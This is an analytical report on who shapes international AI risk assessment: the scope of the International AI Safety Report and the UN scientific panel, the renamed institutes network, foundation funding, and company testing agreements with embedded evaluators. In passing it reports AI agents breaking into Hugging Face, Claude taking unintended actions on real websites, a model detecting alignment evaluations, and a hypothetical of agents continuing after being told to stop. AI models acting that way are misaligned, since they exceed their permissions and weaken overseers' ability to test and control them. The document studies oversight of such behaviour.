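Bengio's team at first interpreted the commission broadly. The Bletchley governments had asked about frontier AI, but the first full edition, in January 2025, covered general-purpose AI, meaning any system that can do a wide variety of tasks, including many ordinary chatbots. It excluded specialised systems, so the report covered a chatbot that an employer asked to rank job applications but not software built only to score them.

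In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still covered only general-purpose AI but narrowed their focus to "emerging risks", which they define as those arising "at the frontier of AI capabilities".

| Subject | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Covered | Covered |
| Crime and manipulation | Covered | Covered |
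| Unreliable systems, loss of control | Covered | Covered |
| Effects on work | Covered | Covered |
| Human autonomy | No section of its own | Covered |
| Bias | Covered | Outside the focus |
| Privacy, copyright, the environment | Covered | Outside the focus |
| Market concentration, the gap between countries in AI research | Covered | No section of its own |

In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, listed concentration of power among the subjects the report reviews, but none of its sections on risks has that title.

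Bengio explained the change by saying that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN's new scientific panel, which could take on broader concerns such as human rights and fairness. He also wrote that the decision followed "extensive consultation", but did not name the people consulted.

There is no public record of British ministers asking for the narrower scope, though planning for the second edition started in February 2025, the same month Peter Kyle announced that the UK institute would not focus on bias. The contents also don't closely follow Kyle's priorities. Bengio's team kept the section on work, which was not among the serious risks Kyle listed, and added one on human autonomy. Bengio also had the authority to narrow the scope without being asked.

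The explanation that the Safety Report left bias and privacy to the UN panel is plausible, but the panel did not yet exist when the report was planned. Governments had promised it in 2024, and the UN formally created it in August 2025, a month after planning for the report's second edition ended. The panel got its first members in the same month that edition came out in 2026.

The UK government has maintained that the 2025 edition was free of "industry or government influence over the content". That may well be true of the findings and wording, but ministers had commissioned a report about the risks of frontier AI and picked its chair before any of it was written.

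### How the UN panel came to exclude military AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much wider scope. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, under which members assess existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. They aren't restricted to frontier models or general-purpose systems, but they aren't allowed to study military uses.

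This exclusion became stricter as governments negotiated. In the second UN (2025) draft, "non-military" only described the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments had promised to set up the panel. The third UN draft added that the resolution "does not touch" military AI. The panel's members might have read that as applying only to the resolution, leaving them free to study military AI later. The fourth UN draft, dated 17 July 2025, ruled out that reading by limiting "the activities of the Panel" to the non-military domain, and the General Assembly kept those words. The drafts don't identify which governments wanted this limit.

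There were decent reasons for the limit. Diplomats already discuss autonomous weapons in other UN meetings, and armies would probably share little evidence with a panel of academics. Without the exclusion, the resolution might not have passed by consensus. But a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model, so a rule that sorts research by who uses a system will often separate related findings about how that system behaves.

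### Forty members and one vote

The Secretary-General held an open call for members in autumn 2025. It drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Governments could also nominate people, but the Secretary-General only had to give those nominations "due consideration" before recommending 40 names. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve.

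The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. According to the UN account of the meeting, the United States asked for the vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Ukraine abstained, partly because it objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine couldn't reject that nominee alone, and two Americans were appointed despite the US vote against the list.

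A bloc of 134 developing countries had wanted governments to have more say in nominations and to give the panel some administrative guidance, but richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

The developing countries had a point, because a government with few AI researchers may struggle to get its concerns heard on a panel of individual experts, while a country with many can rely on its scientists to raise its concerns. The richer countries could reply that if Kenya had a channel for raising its concerns, a government that wanted to suppress a finding could use it too.

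Both sides agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, but Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms.

### How the panel used its freedom

Besides its annual report, the panel can publish short briefs on any subject within its scope "as it deems necessary". Each member has promised not to accept instructions from a government or anyone else. Governments can only make requests. On the day of the appointments, for example, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI) as a "core issue".

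Governments do control the panel's schedule. The panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that governments scheduled for July 2026. The members first met on 3 March, which left them about three months to write the report. A short deadline favours subjects that members already know well, because they have little time to learn about others.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) did not try to cover everything in its preliminary report and chose "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the official page for the document, lists seven domains:

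- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The panel covers much of what the Safety Report had dropped a few months earlier. It cites research on discriminatory lending and on language models' bias against women. It discusses fake sexual images and chatbots that reinforce whatever their users believe, and it links such chatbots to several deaths. It estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. But none of the seven domains is specifically about copyright, so the two panels together still leave a gap.

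Some of the same people help run both the UN panel and the Safety Report. At their first meeting, the UN panel's members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also belong to the UN panel. The overlap should make it easier to divide the work, but both reports could omit a subject that these few people find uninteresting.

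Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN panel emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to publish how it selected and ranked its topics.

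The list of domains suggests that the panel tried to be broad, though the headings don't show how much weight each subject got. Tucker and colleagues are right about method, because the panel gives no reason for putting one risk first except that it is pressing. In February the British representative had urged members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. Member governments set such rules together on the climate and biodiversity panels, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out. The resolution on the AI panel didn't specify who should set them, because governments couldn't agree.

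Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments filter what the panel writes, and there is better evidence on this question. The resolution gives governments no chance to approve the text, and the UN states that findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and they answered to the panel on substance. Oweke writes that governments didn't want to give the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office, but that office now coordinates it.

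The influence of funders is harder to assess. The panel relies on voluntary contributions and thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund without giving amounts or conditions. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest over links between the panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. A conflict of interest is a reason to check how the panel chose its topics, but it isn't evidence that a donor chose them. That check would require the panel's selection method, which is missing.

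Governments may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference when they review the Global Digital Compact in 2027. This gives the panel's members much the same reason to be cautious as EU panel members who hope for a second term.

### The network that dropped "safety"

The international network of testing institutes has no such distance from governments. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Its members first met that November in San Francisco, with the United States as chair.

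In a joint mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways to interpret the tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. The members promised to work "in line with our mandates", so a government that narrowed its institute's remit would also narrow what the institute could contribute to the network. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the first subjects for joint work as the risks of synthetic content (images, sound and text made by AI), tests of foundation models, and risk assessments for advanced systems.

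In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflects the network's "evolving priorities" and the need to keep up with the technology. The trade press immediately noticed that the word "safety" was gone, as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

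It isn't publicly known which government sought the change. Britain and the United States are the obvious candidates, because both had removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. The word "measurement" also suits the American institute, which is part of an agency that has worked on measurement for more than a century. But the change may not have needed much pressure, because "Network of AI Safety Institutes" no longer described the group well once its two best-known members had new names. Canada and Singapore kept "safety" in their institutes' names and stayed in the network, so they evidently accepted the change.

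The joint work has since concentrated on how to test AI. In early 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* described the network as having "re-focused" on the science behind evaluations. The US centre announced the resulting list of practices on its own site, as the NIST news page shows, so it was still taking part. In July the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide explains how to:

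- define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks
- make the results of different tests comparable
- draw out the best performance a model is capable of
- keep records and find errors

Three members also published their own papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole products as well as the models inside them. Canada's argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon. France's advised evaluators who are short of time and money to start with the decision a test would inform and the person who will make it.

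The guide doesn't exclude bias or synthetic content. An evaluator could use it to test a hiring tool as well as hacking ability. Ten governments that disagree about which risks matter can probably still agree on how to keep good records, which is useful because results are of little help if nobody can compare them. But unlike the shared work on synthetic content in 2024, the guide doesn't give an institute a reason to study any particular danger. The French advice also leaves the choice of subject largely to the decision-maker, which for a government institute is usually its sponsor.

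### Which powers governments hold

| Body | Who sets the scope? | Who chooses the members? | Who approves the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at Bletchley set the subject, and the chair decides the details | Britain chose the chair, the chair picks the writers, and governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The chair |
| UN panel | The General Assembly, with the panel choosing topics inside the limits | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The panel |
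| International network | Member governments, through their institutes | Member governments | The institutes, which are government bodies |

The UN panel's limits would be much harder to remove than the Safety Report's, though the two look similar. Bengio could probably have the next Safety Report cover bias again without asking any government. The UN panel can't assess military AI, however much its members want to, unless the General Assembly changes the panel's terms.

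The UN panel's freedom to write its own text matters little for subjects outside its scope. Suppose researchers discover that AI agents often carry on after someone orders them to stop. The panel could report this about agents that manage hospital supplies, even if every government disliked the wording. But it could not assess what the same fault would mean in an agent that selects missile targets, so its report would omit that subject without any official having to delete it.

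This makes a limit on scope harder to notice than a veto over the text, and readers may miss it unless the panel says clearly what it leaves out. The 2026 Safety Report names several of the subjects it dropped, though only in a footnote, and the UN panel discusses the scope of its mandate in a chapter on gaps. Such disclosures are most useful when another body covers the missing subject. Readers who want an assessment of bias can turn from the Safety Report to the UN panel, but those who turn from the UN panel to the Safety Report for military AI will find no section on it.

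## How do foundations and AI companies shape what gets tested?

A few foundations fund much of the independent work on AI's most extreme dangers, and they shape it mainly by naming the subjects they want proposals on. AI developers control testing more directly, because they decide which models outsiders may examine, for how long, and sometimes which findings the outsiders may publish.

### Where the money comes from

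The largest funder of AI safety work is probably Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, Coefficient has made about $336 million in AI safety grants since 2014, or 12% of everything it has given, including about $46 million in 2023.

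Its grants have since become much larger. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes one of $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient in October 2026 and $2.74 million in March for a public tracker of data centres. The tracker money is directed funding, while general support lets Epoch choose its own subjects, at least until it needs the next grant.

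Outsiders can't reliably add up this funding. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a survey of donors, relied on Coefficient's public grants because its author did not know the total of other grants. Evaluators also raise money from several donors at once. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, for work on autonomous AI, self-improving systems, and AI incidents. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

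Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a shared AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. The fund has concentrated on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents.

The UK institute's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included British and Canadian public bodies, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million. So Anthropic and OpenAI pay into a fund run by an institute that tests their models. The sums are small for companies of their size and probably don't give them much influence over the tests. But a shared fund needs a subject that every contributor likes, and alignment suits both a government worried about losing control of AI and a company that wants its product to follow instructions.

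### What the calls for proposals name

| Fund or call | Subjects it names | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient: technical safety (about $40 million) | Alignment, interpretability, control | Coefficient's staff |
| Coefficient: AI governance | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI | Coefficient's staff |
| Coefficient: biosecurity | Engineered biological threats, including those that AI makes easier | Coefficient's staff |
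| Coefficient: health and wellbeing ($10–30 million) | AI's risks and benefits for health, especially in poorer countries | Coefficient's staff |
| Alignment Project (£27 million) | AI systems that don't do what people intend | The UK institute, with outside reviewers |
| Humanity AI ($500 million over five years) | Democracy, education, culture, work, security | The member foundations |

In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving asked for projects that help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Someone who studied biased hiring software would have had to connect that work to such risks or apply elsewhere. The technical call, which Granted AI lists in its grants database, leaves a little more room for research on bias because it includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability methods could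 reveal why a model gives lower scores to people with certain surnames. But the call's other two subjects are alignment and control, which probably encourage applicants to choose examples related to catastrophic risk instead.

Coefficient funds other subjects too. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient's call on health and wellbeing, which covers research and policy on how AI affects people in low- and middle-income countries. The call excludes new AI tools for specific health problems, so it focuses mostly on AI's effects.

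The application process also affects which ideas reach a funder. For its biosecurity call, Coefficient Giving first asked for an expression of interest of up to 500 words. An applicant whose idea fails loses only an afternoon, so even a long shot is worth sending. After the governance call closed, however, Coefficient moved staff from that call to finding important gaps themselves, according to a notice reproduced by Granted AI. A good programme officer may notice a subject that nobody has proposed, but an outsider with an unusual idea now has fewer ways to suggest it, and there will be no rejected applications to show what the funder turned down.

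Some of the people who choose grants used to do the work they now fund. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the research training programme MATS, lists a programme officer who had been a research scientist at Apollo Research, an evaluator that mainly studies deceptive AI. This background helps a programme officer judge technical proposals, but it might also make questions like Apollo's seem more natural to them than a labour economist's.

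### Did a few donors favour catastrophe?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, argued in Wired in November 2022 that a few very rich donors had built the field of AI safety around speculative future dangers, at the expense of harms already happening. Many of these donors were connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a non-profit called Horizon. Critics thought this would steer lawmakers towards distant catastrophes and away from problems such as discrimination.

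Most of the Coefficient calls above cover catastrophic risks or subjects close to them, which supports part of the charge. But the calls don't show that research on present harms lost money as a result. By Longterm Wiki's estimate, 88% of Coefficient's grants went to causes other than AI safety, including global health and farm animal welfare. If Coefficient had never funded AI safety, the money might well have gone to malaria prevention instead of research on hiring software. The complaint about Congress is stronger, because lawmakers have limited time for AI, and attention to one danger can easily leave less for others.

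The main reply is that these subjects were neglected. Coefficient has long chosen causes partly by looking for important problems with few other funders. In 2015 hardly any foundation or government paid for research on losing control of AI, while universities and public funders already supported some work on fairness and privacy. The argument was reasonable then, but it is weaker now that a British prime minister and the heads of the largest AI companies talk about loss of control.

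Other foundations have also put a lot of money into the subjects Gebru thought the donors were ignoring. Longterm Wiki's *Humanity AI — Total Funding Raised* confirms that a coalition of foundations committed $500 million over five years in October 2025. That averages $100 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2023, though Coefficient now gives much more. However, much of the coalition's money will not pay for tests. Longterm Wiki's *Funding Round* records an early coalition grant of $2 million to the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society and argues for stronger regulation. Research on present harms may therefore be better funded than its advocates suggest, while the people who test unreleased models still depend mostly on donors who worry about catastrophe.

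Those donors may soon depend on AI companies' share prices. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public, according to Stan. Anthropic went public in November 2026. A scandal that halved a developer's share price could also shrink the budget of the people investigating it, although donors with AI shares can still fund unwelcome research, and some will want to.

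### What a testing agreement settles

Even a well-funded evaluator needs a model to test. The testing agreement has to specify which version the evaluator gets, how much time it has, what it may test for and who approves the report.

OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had let the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and another private laboratory assess its o3 model, using both early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the final candidates for launch. Testing early copies gives a company more time to fix problems. But testers also need the final version, because faults they found earlier may be gone and new ones may have appeared.

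Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even an excellent test of a model's final version comes too late. A company's own staff may use a model for months before its release, during which it could do serious damage inside the company. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see by sending prompts to the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo thinks a final test couldn't have caught the problem that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound even though Apollo wants more embedded evaluation work for itself.

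A short test can make a model look weaker than it is. METR said in 2025 that it had relatively little time to test o3 and expected the model to perform better with more testing effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A company that allows only a few days for testing can therefore get a milder report without editing it.

Developers and evaluators usually both shape the choice of tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated this work in the areas of long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception and evading oversight, planning laboratory work, and hacking. An Apollo researcher could decide how to look for scheming, but discrimination was not one of the areas.

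In September 2026, OpenAI set out its preferences more formally, naming four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The areas include testing whether safeguards can be bypassed and checking safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company manages an activity's risks adequately. OpenAI said it wanted assessors to identify risks it had missed. This is easier when a risk affects an existing safety case, because an assessor can show that the case is incomplete, but a harm to job applicants may have no safety case.

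Under OpenAI's principles, a developer would also get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. A delay is sensible when a report describes a security flaw that anyone could exploit. But if the delay lasts beyond a model's release, customers will have to decide whether to use the model without seeing the report.

Some agreements have covered several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. So a report can go through company review without losing its substance, at least when the evaluator may tell readers what the review changed.

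### What the US centre gets

According to NIST's March 2026 slides, the US centre has memoranda with three frontier developers that give it access to their models before and after release. The centre shares its results confidentially with the developers to improve safeguards and testing methods. The developers also waive their terms of service so that the centre's staff can attack the models' safeguards. Without the waiver, staff could lose their accounts for successful attacks.

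The centre also has agreements with METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the think tank RAND, several universities and many others. These give it private test questions and company data that helps it track how AI is spreading through the economy. The data is more useful for the centre's work on AI adoption than for its work on AI's dangers, so agreements can add to what a body studies as well as limit it.

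The NIST summary doesn't state how many days the centre has access to each model or whether developers approve its reports. Developer approval has mattered less since June 2026, when the White House stopped the centre from publishing.

### The model Anthropic withheld from Britain

The UK institute has no legal right to see a model, but it has often gained access anyway. It was one of the few organisations to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief. Later in 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

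In a reply published by AJ Bell, the government neither confirmed nor denied this. A spokesperson said the institute continued to "collaborate closely" with developers, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release.

Anthropic's reason for withholding the model isn't publicly known. In June the US government had forced the company to make Mythos and Fable unavailable, which might have made it hesitant to send an unreleased model abroad. It might equally have been protecting commercial secrets or have run short of time.

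By early November, the institute was again testing Anthropic's unreleased models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released on 9 November. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, so even early access may not reveal how it behaves in ordinary use. There is no public explanation of what changed between the withheld model and this one.

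Anthropic had meanwhile interrupted some outside testing because Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes new security requirements for the outside evaluators who test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models. The incidents justified stricter rules, but these may exclude a small university team that can't afford a secure laboratory. It is unclear whether the interruption affected the UK institute.

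A testing body without legal powers will learn most about the companies that cooperate with it. When Anthropic withheld its model, the UK institute could still study OpenAI's, and an outsider reading the institute's reports might have thought OpenAI's models were the ones to worry about.

### Assessors inside the companies

After the Hugging Face break-in, developers began inviting evaluators to work on their premises. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require some redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and wants evaluators to hold no shares in the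 companies they assess.

OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors a month later. The table draws on the assessors' own accounts and on OpenAI text quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Agreed subject | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | METR may tell readers when redactions affect its findings |
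| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
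| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. From early December, its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected alignment tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves each staff member beforehand. The team can ask for more access during the work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

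The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise while only the company is using a model. If Transluce finds such a risk in the internal model, it can tell the board's committee but not the public.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI won't confirm something its staff said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

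METR's work at Anthropic shows how useful those rights can be. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers.

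Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely, including unwelcome ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers still have to trust METR about the evidence, and another evaluator can't check the estimate without similar access.

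### Unpaid assessors and promised access

METR took no fee for its work at Anthropic, nor did Transluce for its work at OpenAI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and providing equipment. Forgoing a fee removes one reason to soften a finding, but if the company doesn't pay the evaluator's staff, a foundation usually has to. An evaluator that refuses company money therefore becomes more dependent on donors such as Coefficient, whose interests also influence which evaluators can afford to send six people into an office for four months.

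Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its project looks more like contract work than independent assessment, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. It may well make OpenAI's models safer by helping the company's engineers, but that doesn't necessarily make it an auditor.

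Critics of the OpenAI programme mostly complained about access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said that employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

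All four OpenAI assessments are about alignment or safeguards, mainly while models are in training or internal use. OpenAI didn't necessarily steer assessors away from discrimination, since researchers can test a released chatbot for bias without access inside the company. But they need that access to study how training produced the bias, and none of the four agreements provides it for that purpose.

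### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced the assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

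The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts may overlap more than either side admits. An employee can break a real confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important, and the company may then enforce that rule more harshly because the information embarrasses it. Outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was fair without knowing what the researchers disclosed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

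Either way, the dismissals could affect what embedded assessors examine. An assessor with six weeks and thousands of records relies on staff to say which ones matter. An employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, one of them apparently over contact with METR, may answer the assessor's questions accurately but volunteer nothing else.

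## Which risks gained or lost attention, and did sponsors cause it?

Sponsors have many ways to steer AI risk bodies, but that doesn't mean the research changed. The best evidence is what researchers published. It shows that work on AI safety grew quickly while work on bias continued, mostly in universities. It also shows that a minister's announcement can be a poor guide to what an institute does next.

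### Counting papers and documents

The largest count is Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading academic conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, while papers on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so the number of ethics papers still grew, from 318 a year to 1,213.

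Silva argues that AI safety neglects harm to Black people, and found that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. That count is low partly because the definitions put most work on bias in language models under ethics. Safety and ethics papers together included 1,778 on fairness and discrimination, but only 28 on control of uncooperative AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined, with just one on biological risk. Most safety papers were about how models work inside, how to bypass their safeguards, or how to train them to behave.

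Which risks appear to get the most attention also depends on how broadly safety is defined. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review that used a broader definition, sorted papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning unusual data that can make a system fail.

More people may study biological risk than the single conference paper suggests, because much of this work probably never reaches a conference and some of it is secret. In *Our Research Agenda* (2025), the UK institute lists dangerous science among its priorities but withholds the details. Any count of published work will therefore understate the most sensitive subjects.

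Government documents have a different bias, towards risks that officials already know how to regulate. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 on 24 risks. The table shows eight of those risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all documents | Share of those mentions with detailed measures |
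|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 130 | 19% | 38% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16% | 43% |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 13% | 43% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12% | 29% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 5% |

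More than twice as many documents mention discrimination as mention AI pursuing its own goals, which is evidence against the view that fear of rogue AI displaced concern about discrimination in Washington. But the documents include bills that never passed, and they span three presidential terms, so we can't tell from the totals whether attention changed with the president. Hung and colleagues also warn that a risk with few mentions may already fall under general laws, which they did not count.

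Companies' own reports come closer to showing a decline in attention to bias. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with new models and scored their coverage of each subject from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (a detailed evaluation). Google, Meta and Anthropic all gave less detail on bias in later releases. Outside researchers wrote about bias much more thoroughly. In an anonymous interview, someone at a for-profit developer said of bias, "it's something we downplay", and blamed "the current political climate".

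The dates only partly support that explanation. The average score for bias was 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, its lowest since early 2022. A year later it was 1.09. These averages vary because different companies release models each quarter, but Donald Trump's re-election can't have caused the low score in 2024 because it happened after that quarter.

Few researchers at companies or universities were studying how chatbots influence their users. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched 9,439 generative AI papers published up to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They found about 22 papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, and none on addiction or relationships with chatbots. Their keyword search would have missed papers that use other words, but it is unlikely to have missed a whole field.

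### The UK institute kept studying persuasion

The UK institute's work on persuasion seems to have grown since it was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, which suggests that the renaming did not limit it to studying security. Its blog has one post labelled "Human Influence" from before the renaming and four from after it. The team was still recruiting in 2026, with a June deadline, according to an AISI job advert.

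Its experiments were unusually large. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reported results from nearly 100,000 participants in three lines of research.

In the largest study, researchers at the institute and several universities tested how persuasive 19 models were on more than 700 political issues, with over 76,000 participants. The institute's *How do AI models persuade?* summarises the resulting paper in *Science*. Gausen put the persuasive effect of the most advanced models at 12 to 16 percentage points. With extra training, small models that anyone can download became just as persuasive.

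Another 16,000 people played games in which they had a reason to keep a secret from an AI system. The systems were better than humans at getting the players to reveal the secret.

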